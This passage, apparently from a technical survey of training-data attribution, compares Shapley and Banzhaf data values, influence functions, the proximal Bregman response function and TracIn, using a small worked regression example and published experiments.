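- **Linearity:** if v is a weighted sum of two behaviours, each score is the same weighted sum of the scores for those behaviours. An example's score for a whole test set is then the sum of its scores for the separate queries.
- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to v on all the data minus v on none.

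The third premise is a theorem, and its proof shows what each axiom does. Any v is a constant plus a weighted sum, with positive or negative weights, of all-or-nothing tasks, each worth 1 if every member of some group T is present and 0 otherwise. In such a task, examples outside T score zero because they are null players. The members of T have equal scores by symmetry, and efficiency makes each score 1/|T|, where |T| is the size of T. By linearity, an example's score for v is the same weighted sum of its scores on these tasks.

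In the running example, the value of having at least one copy of A equals one task for each copy, minus one for each pair of copies, plus one for all three. Each of these terms is split equally among the copies in it. A1 is in one single-copy term, two pairs and the triple, so its score is 1 − 2 × 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3.

The share 1/|T| is justified only if we require efficiency. Leave-one-out influence and the Banzhaf value both satisfy the other three axioms but assign different shares. Leave-one-out influence gives every member of T the full 1, because removing any of them makes the task fail, so A1 gets 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The Banzhaf value gives each member 1/2 for a pair and 1/4 for a triple, so A1 gets 1 − 1 + 1/4 = 1/4.

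Ghorbani and Zou's original version of the argument listed null player, symmetry and additivity but not efficiency, and wrongly claimed that the Shapley value was the only score with these properties, up to a constant factor. They also wrote that leave-one-out influence does not meet the conditions, although it does. Kwon and Zou give the correct result, which is that the axioms without efficiency allow any semivalue. Wang, Mittal and colleagues include all four axioms, so the theorem holds in their version, and the remaining dispute is about whether to accept the axioms.

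Few people object to the null-player and symmetry axioms. Linearity has some critics, mainly researchers who want to pay contributors. They propose the least core, which keeps efficiency and chooses scores so that no group gets much less in total than it could achieve alone. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) prefers it because groups of creators would have less reason to withdraw their work. In the four-example dataset, the least core happens to give the same scores as the Shapley value.

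*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) notes that a score can be equitable by these standards without being good for choosing which data to train on.

### Must the scores add up to the total?

Kwon and Zou call efficiency "not essential" in machine learning, and Wang and Jia agree. Accuracy, unlike money, may not be something to divide among the training examples. Many applications also use only the ranking of the examples, as when an engineer inspects the lowest-scoring ones for errors. Doubling every Shapley value would violate efficiency without changing the ranking.

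The point about doubling is correct, but dropping the efficiency axiom can still change rankings because it also allows different weights on subset sizes. Suppose B's desired output is 0.3 instead of 1. B then adds 0.3 to every subset, while the copies of A contribute as before. Each copy of A ranks above B by Shapley value (1/3 against 0.3) but below B by Banzhaf value (1/4 against 0.3). Kwon and Zou prove that two semivalues with the same total for every v are the same semivalue, so efficiency determines all the weights, not just the scale.

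Rescaling the Banzhaf values to give the right total does not work either. In the original example, multiplying them by 2/1.75 would give B a score of about 1.14, even though B adds exactly 1 to every subset. The factor would also differ between queries, so the scores would no longer satisfy linearity.

The main argument for efficiency is that it makes each score a share of a total. Wang, Mittal and colleagues have in mind royalties for the creators of training data, where a fixed pool of money must be divided completely. Asking how much of the prediction of 2 came from each example also requires dividing a total completely. But the effects of separate deletions need not add up, as the running example showed, and forcing them to would misstate at least one of them. The case for efficiency is therefore strong when the purpose is to divide a total, but weak for most other purposes.

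### Noise and the choice of weights

Without the efficiency requirement, another criterion has to determine the weights. Wang and Jia propose choosing the score whose rankings are most resistant to errors in v, such as those from retraining noise.

They measure resistance by the safety margin. For two examples that v separates by at least τ, on average, at every subset size, the safety margin is the smallest error in v that could remove or reverse the difference in their scores. The size of an error is the square root of the sum of its squares over all subsets. For leave-one-out influence, the margin is τ. For the Banzhaf value, it is τ × 2^(n/2 − 1), the largest of any semivalue. With 20 examples, this is 512τ, compared with about 13τ for the Shapley value.

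These figures exaggerate the practical difference. Twenty examples have about a million subsets, so an error of 512τ spread evenly is only τ/2 per subset. The Shapley value has a small margin because a few very small and very large subsets carry much of its weight. The worst-case error falls on those subsets, whereas random variation between training runs is not directed at them. Wang and Jia acknowledge that their guarantee covers the worst case and may be too pessimistic when the source of the noise is known.

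In their experiment with ordinary training noise, the Banzhaf value still ranked images much more consistently than the other two measures. They scored 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was about 0.001 for leave-one-out influence, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. They had to estimate the scores from a sample of subsets, so part of the gap may come from the efficient Banzhaf estimator rather than the definition.

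Wang and Jia also discuss defining v as the average performance over many runs. The exact Shapley value would then contain no training noise, but estimating it would be computationally difficult. Their case for the Banzhaf value therefore rests mainly on which quantity is feasible to measure. That is a good reason to choose it, but a stable score does not necessarily measure what the researcher wants to know. Their criterion also does not single out one score. Some semivalues that weight odd and even subset sizes differently have the same safety margin, and Wang and Jia reject them only because there is no natural reason for such weights.

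Kwon and Zou recommend giving more weight to small subsets. As a training set grows, adding one more example usually changes the model less, while the measured contributions vary more with the choice of the other examples. They illustrate this with classification datasets of 200 examples each, in which they mislabelled a tenth of the examples. In small subsets, the mislabelled examples contributed clearly less than the correct ones. In subsets of more than about 150 examples, the contributions of the two groups overlapped on all the datasets shown. The Shapley value gives these uninformative subset sizes the same weight as the rest.

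Kwon and Zou used the scores to find mislabelled examples in 15 datasets and measured success by the F1-score, which combines the share of flagged examples that were really mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that were flagged. Beta(16, 1), which strongly favours small subsets, averaged 0.458, and the Shapley value averaged 0.411. Using only single-example subsets gave 0.442, lower than Beta(16, 1), because training often failed on so little data. The Shapley value was slightly better than the others at removing the worst examples from the full dataset one after another. Kwon and Zou explain that contributions to large subsets matter more for that task, and conclude that the best weights may depend on the purpose.

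The two proposals change the Shapley value in opposite directions. In the running example, Beta(16, 1) raises the score of each copy from 1/3 to 8/9, while the Banzhaf value lowers it to 1/4. The evidence for each proposal is about finding bad labels or getting repeatable rankings, so it doesn't settle how much credit a redundant example deserves.

### Do very small training sets matter?

The first premise of the argument requires v to have a relevant value for every subset. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, give a case where v has no value for some subsets. An analyst fits an ordinary linear regression with 100 input variables to 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records, the fit has no unique solution. The analyst could switch to a regularised regression for those subsets, or treat them as useless and give them the same v as no data.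 Both choices are reasonable, and neither affects the model fitted to all 1,000 records.

With 1,000 records, subsets of fewer than 100 carry a tenth of the Shapley value's weight, so the choice can change the scores considerably. It would hardly affect the Banzhaf value, because nearly all subsets contain between 450 and 550 records, and it would not affect leave-one-out influence.

Suppose that, in the four-example dataset, we consider subsets of fewer than three examples too small to train on and leave the model's weights at zero for them. The final model and the effect of deleting any one example stay the same, but B's Shapley value falls from 1 to 3/4, and the value of each copy rises from 1/3 to 5/12. Diehl and Wilson found a rule of this kind in a public data-valuation package, which by default ignores subsets of fewer than five examples, whatever the model or dataset.

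Averaging over subsets smaller than the full dataset gives credit to redundant examples, which would otherwise get none. In an experiment on poisoned photographs, Lin and colleagues found that removing up to half of the training data at random had no effect on the prediction they were studying, although the prediction depended on the data. It changed only when the subsets contained between 10 and 50 per cent of the examples. Since this range is unknown in advance, they average over several sizes. Their result supports using moderately small subsets, but not giving subsets of two or three examples out of thousands the same total weight as subsets of any other size, as the Shapley value does.

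Wang, Mittal and colleagues, who defend the Shapley axioms, accept much of this criticism. They write that the retraining version measures an average contribution to models trained on different subsets, which can differ considerably from the contribution to the model in use. They would keep that version for studying a learning procedure in general. For a particular model they propose In-Run Data Shapley, which applies the Shapley formula to the individual steps of the actual training run. This avoids retraining on small subsets, but the same model and dataset can then have two sets of Shapley values. The axioms don't favor either set, because each satisfies them for its own v.

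### What uniqueness leaves open

The theorem gives one Shapley value for each combination of a utility v and a list of players. Data values depend on both the utility and the weights, but the axioms determine only the weights (*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, 2025).

The choice of v can matter more than the choice of weights. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) ranked the training examples in each of eight datasets twice, once with accuracy as v and once with the F1-score, two standard measures of classifier performance (*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*). The correlation between the two Shapley rankings was −0.47 on a credit dataset, so examples ranked high with one measure tended to rank low with the other. It was −0.19 on the Titanic passenger data and 0.95 on a breast cancer dataset. The two Banzhaf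 rankings agreed more closely than the two Shapley rankings on seven of the eight datasets, with correlations of 0.87 on the credit data and 0.94 on the Titanic data. The exception was the Pol dataset, where the correlation was 0.40 for Banzhaf and 0.67 for Shapley.

Even the nearest-neighbour formula depends on the choice of v. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, replaced the original v with one they think better reflects the model's performance. The new Shapley values were just as fast to compute and better at finding mislabelled examples on most datasets.

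Ghorbani and Zou anticipated the objection, arguing that the value of an example should depend on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the data, since a patient's record may be useful for predicting one disease and useless for another. This reply is convincing when different choices of v correspond to different purposes, but it does not help someone who has no reason to prefer accuracy to the F1-score, or who has to invent a rule for tiny subsets. Diehl and Wilson add that a dishonest valuer could easily search through the defensible options and pick the one that favours certain contributors. When v is the prediction for a particular query, as in the running example, there are fewer choices to make, but someone must still decide how to treat small subsets.

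The players can also be either the examples or the people who supplied them. Suppose one person supplied A1, another supplied A2 and A3, and a third supplied B. If the examples are the players, the Shapley value gives the first two people 1/3 and 2/3. If the people are the players, these two are interchangeable, because either can supply everything there is to learn about w₁, and each gets 1/2. The second person gets more when the examples are the players because the same example is counted twice.

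With the Banzhaf value, the second person gets 1/2 either way. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that this holds whenever contributions shrink as the data grows and an exact copy adds nothing to the original. Copying can still lower other people's values. The first person's Banzhaf value is 1/2 when the people are the players and 1/4 when the examples are.

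Supporters of the Shapley value have tried to solve the problem by adding requirements. In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) consider a company that splits its data among shell companies to raise its total score. They propose a score for groups and prove that it is the only one that prevents this. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) deals with contributors who submit copies or paraphrases of the same material, and clusters related items before scoring. Someone still has to decide how similar items must be to share a cluster.

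## Influence functions: the effect of reweighting an example slightly

An influence function is the rate at which the measured behaviour changes as one example's weight in the training loss changes slightly. Calculus gives this rate using only the finished model, whereas leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values generally require training new models on altered data. Multiplying the rate by the example's whole weight estimates its leave-one-out influence. Hampel developed the idea in robust statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought it to machine learning in 2017.

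### Deriving the formula

Let J(w) be the average training loss over n examples, Lᵢ(w) the loss on example i, and ŵ the parameters that minimize J. If we add ε to the weight of example i, the training loss becomes J(w) + εLᵢ(w), and its lowest point moves from ŵ to w(ε). We derive how fast w(ε) moves as ε changes.

1. The gradient is zero at a lowest point, so ∇J(w(ε)) + ε∇Lᵢ(w(ε)) = 0 for every small ε.
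2. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives H × dw/dε + ∇Lᵢ(ŵ) = 0, where H is the Hessian of J at ŵ. Hence dw/dε = −H⁻¹∇Lᵢ(ŵ).
3. Let m be the measured behaviour. By the chain rule, it changes at the rate dm/dε = −∇m(ŵ)ᵀH⁻¹∇Lᵢ(ŵ). This is the influence function.
4. Each example has weight 1/n in J, so setting ε = −1/n deletes example i. If the rate stayed constant all the way, the deletion would change m by (1/n)∇m(ŵ)ᵀH⁻¹∇Lᵢ(ŵ).

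The last expression estimates m without the example minus m with it. The estimated influence is the negative of this difference when m is a prediction, and the difference itself when m is the loss on the query, because the sign convention is reversed for loss.

∇Lᵢ measures how strongly the example still pulls on the trained parameters. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts that pull into a movement of the parameters, which is larger in directions that the rest of the data constrains weakly. Multiplying by ∇m converts the movement into a change in m at the query. H⁻¹∇m is the same for every training example, so an engineer can compute it once per query and multiply it by each example's gradient.

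Step 2 works only if H has an inverse. According to Mlodozeniec and colleagues, the loss does not also have to be convex, although many accounts include this requirement. If ŵ is one of several separate low points, the formula still gives the movement of that low point, but not whether a new training run would end up there.

For linear regression, the formula reduces to (x_qᵀ H⁻¹ x_i) × r_i, where H is now the Hessian of the summed loss. Cook's exact formula for deletion also multiplies this by 1/(1 − h_i), where h_i is the example's leverage, so the influence function underestimates the effect of every deletion. For example, A1 has a leverage of 1/3, and when its desired output is 4, the estimated effect is 2/3, while retraining gives 1. The error is small when the dataset is large and the model has few parameters, because a typical example then has a leverage close to zero.

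### The running example

With the original desired outputs, the trained model fits all four examples exactly. Every residual is zero, so every gradient ∇Lᵢ is zero and every influence-function score is zero. This matches leave-one-out influence for the copies of A but not for B, because removing B lowers the prediction from 2 to 1.

Suppose B's weight in the summed loss is s instead of 1. The loss along w₂ is then ½s(w₂ − 1)², which is lowest at w₂ = 1 for every positive s. The prediction therefore stays at 2 until s reaches zero, which removes B, and then jumps to 1. The influence function is the slope of the prediction with respect to s at s = 1, which is zero. Extending that slope to s = 0 wrongly implies that deleting B would not change the prediction.

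The jump happens only if training continues until the model fits the data. In a run of fifty steps, reducing B's weight to a tenth would leave w₂ at about 0.4, so the prediction would fall gradually as B's weight fell.

A penalty on large weights also removes the jump. Suppose training minimises the mean loss plus (λ/2)|w|², with λ = 1/4. The penalty pulls both weights towards zero, to w₁ = 3/4 and w₂ = 1/2, where the prediction is 1.25. The Hessian now has 1 and 1/2 on the diagonal. The residuals are 1/4 for each copy of A and 1/2 for B, so the scores are no longer zero.

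| Removed | Prediction after retraining | True drop | Estimated drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.25 | | |
| One copy of A | 1.167 | 0.083 | 0.0625 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All three copies of A | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |

The estimate for B is half the true value because the slope gets steeper as B's weight falls. With weight s on B, w₂ equals s/(s + 1). Removing the first half of B's weight lowers w₂ from 1/2 to 1/3, and removing the second half lowers it from 1/3 to 0. The influence function uses the gentler initial slope for the whole removal. For the group of three copies, the estimate is the sum of the three separate estimates, so it doesn't account for each deletion making the remaining copies more important.

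A weaker penalty makes the estimate for B worse. With λ = 1/400, removing B lowers the prediction by 0.99, but the estimated drop is only 0.0098.

For these figures, we still divided the examples' summed loss by 4 after deleting one, which matches setting ε = −1/n in the derivation. Dividing by 3 instead would give the data more weight relative to the penalty. Removing one copy of A would then raise the prediction to about 1.30, so the copy's leave-one-out influence would change from positive to negative.

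### Damping

A neural network with more parameters than training examples usually has directions in which the parameters can move without changing the training loss. The Hessian H is then singular, so it has no inverse. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, the loss may also have negative curvature in some directions. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + δI, where I is the identity matrix and δ is a small positive number.

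The penalty in the previous example is part of training and pulls the weights towards zero, whereas damping is added only after training, when computing the scores. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, show that damping has the same effect as adding (δ/2)|w − ŵ|² to the training loss, which keeps the weights close to their trained values.

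The size of δ therefore affects what the scores measure. In the penalised example, B's undamped score is four times that of a copy of A. As δ grows, the ratio falls towards 2, because H matters less and the score becomes proportional to the product of the two gradients.

### Basu, Pope and Feizi's evidence of fragility

In 2017, Koh and Liang showed that influence functions worked on a neural network with 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether the result held for other networks. They began with small networks trained on the Iris dataset of flower measurements, where they could calculate the Hessian exactly. They then used Spearman rank correlation to compare the influence-function ranking of training examples with the ranking from retraining.

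With weight decay, which penalises large weights, the correlation for one small network was 0.97. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.51, and the Hessian became singular and needed damping. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making networks deeper also lowered it. Approximating the inverse Hessian made only a marginal difference on Iris. On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues found that even the retraining results could be noisy and inaccurate, which left no reliable standard for comparison.

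They blame the failures largely on the straight-line approximation. In deeper networks, the loss had sharper curvature and the formula's predicted parameter changes were further from the actual ones. This resembles the problem with B under a weak penalty, where the initial slope poorly predicts the effect of removing the whole example.

*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) later re-examined these experiments, including the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate influence functions. On Iris, Basu and colleagues removed an example and continued training from the finished model for 7,500 steps, rather than retraining from scratch. Their Iris results therefore can't be due to a new run starting from a different point and reaching a different solution.

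### Five sources of mismatch

Bae and colleagues divided the difference between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Each part corresponds to one change in the calculation, and the five changes lead from full retraining to the influence score used in practice.

1. **Warm-start gap:** retraining from the finished model can lead to different parameters than retraining from the original starting point.
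2. **Proximity gap:** damping keeps the parameters close to the trained ones, while ordinary retraining lets them move freely.
3. **Non-convergence gap:** if training stopped early, retraining from the finished model also includes the effect of training for longer.
4. **Linearisation error:** the formula extends the initial slope in a straight line.
5. **Solver error:** software usually approximates H⁻¹∇m instead of computing it exactly.

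In the running example, the warm-start gap accounts for the whole error on B. If we delete B and continue training from the weights (1, 1), no remaining example has a gradient along w₂, so w₂ stays at 1 and the prediction stays at 2. The influence-function score of zero is exactly right for this kind of retraining.

The same example shows the non-convergence gap if training stops after two steps, with weights of 0.51 and 0.19 and a prediction of 0.70. If we then delete B and continue training, the copies of A raise w₁ to 1 while w₂ stays at 0.19, so the prediction rises to 1.19. This increase comes entirely from training longer on the other examples, although it could be mistaken for an effect of deleting B.

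Bae and colleagues call the first three differences gaps, because they separate different target quantities, and reserve "error" for the last two. For each of a range of models, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured how much each difference changed the model's outputs on the training data. For logistic regression with a penalty, all five differences were small and influence functions predicted retraining well. For neural networks, the three gaps dominated. In a small language model trained for only ten passes through the data, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

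Bae and colleagues did not find the strong effect of depth that Basu and colleagues had reported, and they found smaller linearisation errors in wider networks. The disagreement may partly reflect how the two teams divided up the mismatch. Bae and colleagues measured linearisation error after adding the proximity term, which keeps the parameters from moving far and so makes the linear approximation more accurate. Some of the error that Basu and colleagues attributed to linearisation would therefore count as a proximity gap in Bae and colleagues' analysis.

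### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues then defined a target quantity that includes all three gaps, leaving only linearisation and solver error between it and an influence function. They call it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. For a trained model with parameters wˢ, the PBRF for removing example i is the set of parameters that minimises

(1/n) × Σⱼ Dⱼ − (1/n) × Lᵢ(w) + (δ/2)|w − wˢ|².

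Dⱼ measures how far the prediction on training example j has moved from the trained model's prediction. For the squared loss, it is half the squared difference between them. For other losses, it is a Bregman divergence, which is the loss at the new prediction minus the value there of the tangent to the loss curve at the old prediction. Without the middle term, the minimum would be at wˢ, even if training had stopped early. The middle term lowers the objective as the loss on example i rises, which cancels that example's effect on the weights, and the last term is the damping.

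Influence functions matched this quantity much better than they matched retraining. The following table shows how well influence-function estimates of changes in test loss correlate with the changes under each target, for networks that Bae and colleagues trained on a tenth of MNIST. The first number in each cell is the Pearson correlation, which measures how close two sets of numbers come to a straight-line relationship, and the second is the Spearman correlation.

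| Network | PBRF | Retraining from the trained model | Retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network of fully connected layers, and the other four are image networks of increasing complexity. With only 20 deletions per network, the smaller correlations are imprecise, but the contrast between the first and last columns is too large and consistent to be an accident. The MLP's −0.55 is not good evidence that influence functions reverse the true order, since the Spearman correlation for the same data is 0.01. For LeNet, the rankings agree less well, at 0.52, even though the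 Pearson correlation is 0.93.

### Does the PBRF help someone who wanted to know about retraining?

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not necessarily fragile, but accurately estimate something other than the effect of removing data and retraining from scratch. A company deciding whether to drop a data supplier and retrain still needs to know that effect, and the results in the table give it little reason to trust influence functions as an estimate.

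Bae and colleagues reply that most uses do not depend on exact retraining, and show that the PBRF can also identify influential and mislabelled examples. They add that when training stopped early, retraining mixes the effect of one example with the effect of training longer, so the PBRF can be more informative for anyone who wants to isolate the example's effect. The PBRF also gives developers a definite quantity to test a new solver against, which success at finding bad labels does not.

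These are good reasons for a developer, and for someone who wants to know how a particular model would respond to a small correction. The success with mislabelled examples is weaker evidence that the PBRF is the right account of influence, because scores with quite different definitions can also find bad labels.

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) object in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that the PBRF has an unusual objective, tailored to be closer to influence functions. The objection has some force, because the PBRF's definition already includes the three largest departures from retraining. The high correlations therefore cannot show that the PBRF is worth knowing. The experiments did show that linearisation and solver error, which could have made the correlations low, were usually not large.

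The PBRF also depends on δ, which is not chosen in training, so two analysts who use different values can report different influences for the same example even if both compute the PBRF perfectly. In the running example after two steps, the PBRF for removing B lowers the prediction by 0.2025/δ. With δ = 1 the drop is about 0.20, close to the 0.19 that B added in those two steps. With δ = 0.1 the drop is about 2.0, nearly three times the prediction of 0.70. B is an extreme case because no other example constrains w₂. For A1, whose copies still constrain w₁, the same change in δ raises the drop only from 0.08 to 0.20.

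The PBRF's definition suits the task that Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) took on in *Steering by Influence*. They wanted to push a language model's output towards a concept, while largely preserving its other abilities, by changing its internal activations as it runs. Retraining from scratch would be the wrong comparison because the aim is to adjust the existing model. They gave more weight to examples that would strengthen the concept with little change to the model's predictions on reference data. Their method outperformed earlier steering methods of the same type at suppressing toxic text and inducing chosen concepts.

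### Sensitivity to further training

Wei and colleagues consider a common situation in which someone downloads a model and has its training data but not the training procedure or any intermediate snapshots. They argue that it is unclear how anyone could determine what an example contributed to the model without these, so they propose measuring how sensitive the finished model is to the example instead.

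Their standard is further training. Starting from the finished model, one copy trains further on all the data and another on all the data except example i. For a prediction, the example's sensitivity is

average of (prediction after further training on everything − prediction after further training without i),

where the average covers the random order of the examples. Subtracting the two results removes most of the effect of simply training for longer, which was the problem behind the non-convergence gap.

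In the running example, a fully trained model has no sensitivity to B, since both copies stay at (1, 1). If the original training stopped after two steps, one further step gives B a sensitivity of 0.081, and training to convergence gives 0.81. The amount of further training is therefore also a free setting, and Wei and colleagues leave open how much is right. Unlike δ, it refers to something an engineer could do to the model.

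They show mathematically that several existing methods approximate this standard. Treating the loss as linear near the finished model gives the product of the example's gradient and the query's. Including curvature gives the damped influence function. If the model has not converged, their derivation also produces a term that the standard formula omits. This term arises because removing an example changes the curvature that guides further training.

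To test the approximations, Wei and colleagues removed 50 or 100 training examples one at a time, using models trained on tabular, image and text data, and averaged the results over 100 random orders. On the tabular data, the plain gradient product matched the results of further training well at first, but the match got worse as training continued. Influence functions held up better over longer training but never matched those results as closely as the gradient product's best match. All the methods did much worse on the image classifier and the text model.

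Wei and colleagues say the results leave "something to be desired". Their argument that gradient methods suit this setting better than they suit retraining is mathematically reasonable, but it does not make the scores accurate. Averaging over more random orders brought the results of further training closer to the estimates, and most of the improvement came from the first 10 or 20 orders. Some of the apparent error was therefore noise in the further-training results used as the standard for comparison.

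### Averaging over training runs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues make a similar argument about noise in retraining from scratch. They defend leave-one-out influence as a target and argue that influence functions can predict it once researchers average over enough runs. Earlier tests compared estimates with one or a few noisy retrainings, so even a perfect estimate of the average effect would have correlated poorly with the results.

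Influence functions can be justified theoretically by connecting them with unrolled differentiation, which follows a slight change in an example's weight through every step of training. At each step, the curvature of the loss shrinks the accumulated shift in the parameters, and the example's gradient adds to it. Near a minimum, these two effects balance when the Hessian times the shift equals the gradient, which is the influence-function formula. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that unrolled differentiation approaches influence functions when training settles into a local minimum, even if the loss is not convex. Their proof requires, among other conditions, that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and that training converges quickly enough. The limit can still differ from an influence function in directions where the loss is flat, although this difference barely affected predictions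 in their experiment.

The most direct evidence comes from a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. The team trained 500 models with different random seeds on the full data and 500 more for each of four examples, with that example left out. They then compared predicted and actual outputs for one query. The correlation was close to zero for individual models but approached 0.9 for averages over hundreds of seeds.

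That experiment used unrolled differentiation to make the predictions. In a separate test on an even smaller network, influence functions had a correlation of about 0.9 with unrolled differentiation late in training. The two correlations of 0.9 were measured on different sets of numbers, and even on the same set they would guarantee a correlation of only 0.62 between influence functions and retraining. The team's NeurIPS poster states that influence functions "can do leave-one-out". This is plausible for small networks, but four deleted examples and one query are weak evidence for it.

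A larger experiment also supports the distributional view. The team trained ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and used influence functions to choose 5,000 of the 50,000 training images to remove. In one version, they chose a separate set for each model and retrained the model with its original seed. In the other, they used average scores to choose one set to remove for all ten models. If the scores accurately predicted individual runs, removing the separate sets should have improved accuracy at least as much, but removing the shared set improved it more on average. This counts against treating a score as a prediction about one seed. It is weaker evidence about deleting single images, because the effect of removing 5,000 images is much easier to detect.

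Averaging also cannot correct an error that is the same in every run. In the running example, B's expected influence is 1 when the starting value of w₂ varies at random around 0, but every influence-function score for B is zero, so their average is too. The theorem still holds because it concerns slight reweighting, which has no effect in B's case. The error comes from using the theorem to predict the effect of deleting B completely. This error should usually be smaller in a large dataset, where most examples have much less leverage than B, but it can remain large for the rare examples on which particular predictions depend.

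### Which of these answers are compatible?

The PBRF and further training are compatible, because both describe how a particular finished model responds to local changes. For the fully trained running example, both give B an influence of zero, as does retraining from the trained weights. They differ when training stopped early, because further training uses the real desired outputs, while the PBRF penalizes changes to the model's existing predictions. An influence function can approximate both, but closely matching one does not guarantee closely matching the other.

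Distributional attribution concerns the training procedure, so it is also compatible with both. An influence function computed on one model can estimate that model's sensitivity, and averaging influence functions over many models can estimate the expected effect of retraining. In the running example, these two targets have different values for B (0 and 1), so a user still has to choose between them.

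Bae and colleagues and Mlodozeniec and colleagues seem to disagree about whether influence functions predict retraining from scratch, but noise may explain much of the conflict. The low correlations in the MNIST table compare each estimate with a single retraining, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues would expect a low correlation with one noisy run. Averaging over many retrainings will remove the warm-start gap if it is mostly random variation in where training ends up, but not if deleting an example moves the average outcome in a way that no local calculation can detect, as with B. Repeating the comparison on networks such as ResNet-20, with hundreds of retrainings per deletion, would show which explanation is right.

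The description of influence functions as fragile is also still partly correct. Basu and colleagues were right that the scores often fail to predict the result of a given retraining. They argued that this happens because curvature makes the linear approximation fail. That explanation is harder to reconcile with the small linearisation errors that Bae and colleagues found, although it does describe what happens with B.

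### Approximating the curvature

These interpretations describe what an accurate influence function would measure, but computing one for a large model is difficult. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, making it too large to store, let alone invert.

Most current methods begin with the Gauss–Newton approximation, which keeps the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the loss and drops the part that comes from the curvature of the model. For standard losses, the approximation never has negative curvature, which can be an advantage over the full Hessian. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, the LiSSA solver consistently matched the results of further training better with the Gauss–Newton version than with the true Hessian.

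K-FAC simplifies the matrix further by treating each layer of the network separately and approximating its curvature with a combination of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has 10¹² entries, while the two small matrices have two million in total. EK-FAC also corrects the estimated strength of the curvature in each direction, which requires another pass through the training data.

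Such approximations can rank examples well but get the size of their effects wrong by a large factor. Mlodozeniec and colleagues correct this by multiplying the approximate inverse by a single number. They choose the number by checking how well the inverse undoes the true Hessian on the gradients of training examples. The correction does not change the ranking by average effect, but it matters for predicting how the whole distribution of outputs will shift.

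*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, November 2026) compared three approximations, GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC, on small language models trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. GradSim uses only gradient similarity and ignores curvature, while TrackStar estimates curvature from compressed gradients. For each grammatical pattern or fact, the researchers trained one model on the full data and another after removing the relevant sentences. They kept only the queries that the first model answered correctly and the second did not, then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences were among those removed.

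K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. The best results on grammar ranged from 86 per cent for sentences such as "There are few cars" to 30 per cent for reflexives such as "himself", and the best results on facts were at most 35 per cent. The EK-FAC correction did not clearly improve on K-FAC. The earlier results that Sindlinger and colleagues cite are mixed. Hong and colleagues (2025) found that K-FAC methods approximate the curvature better than methods that ignore it, and Quirke and colleagues (2026) found that, after fine-tuning, K-FAC methods match leave-one-out retraining better than TrackStar does. But Jaburi and colleagues (2025) found that EK-FAC and plain gradient similarity often performed about equally.

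The November comparison supports modelling the curvature, but it does not measure how accurately any method estimates leave-one-out influence. The test counts every sentence outside the filtered set as a miss, even though some may have helped the model. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, could help it learn "The boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues also scaled every gradient to the same length so that a few very large ones would not dominate. For facts, 22 per cent of K-FAC's top ten sentences were then fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the scaling, which gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very short text.

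## TracIn and its relatives: credit along the training run

Influence functions give every example in the four-example dataset a score of zero, because each example's loss gradient is zero at the final weights. TracIn measures the earlier training steps, when nonzero gradients raised the prediction from 0 to 2.

### The ideal definition

Suppose that every training step uses a single example. Let θₜ be the model's parameters just before step t, and L_q the loss on the query. Garima and colleagues define the ideal TracIn score of example i as

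sum of L_q(θₜ) − L_q(θₜ₊₁) over the steps t that used example i.

The scores of all the examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss from the start of training to the end. This is because each step uses exactly one example, so the sum counts each step's change in loss once.

If the measured behaviour is the prediction, the score is the rise in the prediction over the same steps. Suppose training makes one pass through the four-example dataset in the order A1, A2, A3, B, with a step size of 1.

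| Example used | Weights before | Weights after | Prediction after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| A2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| A3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |

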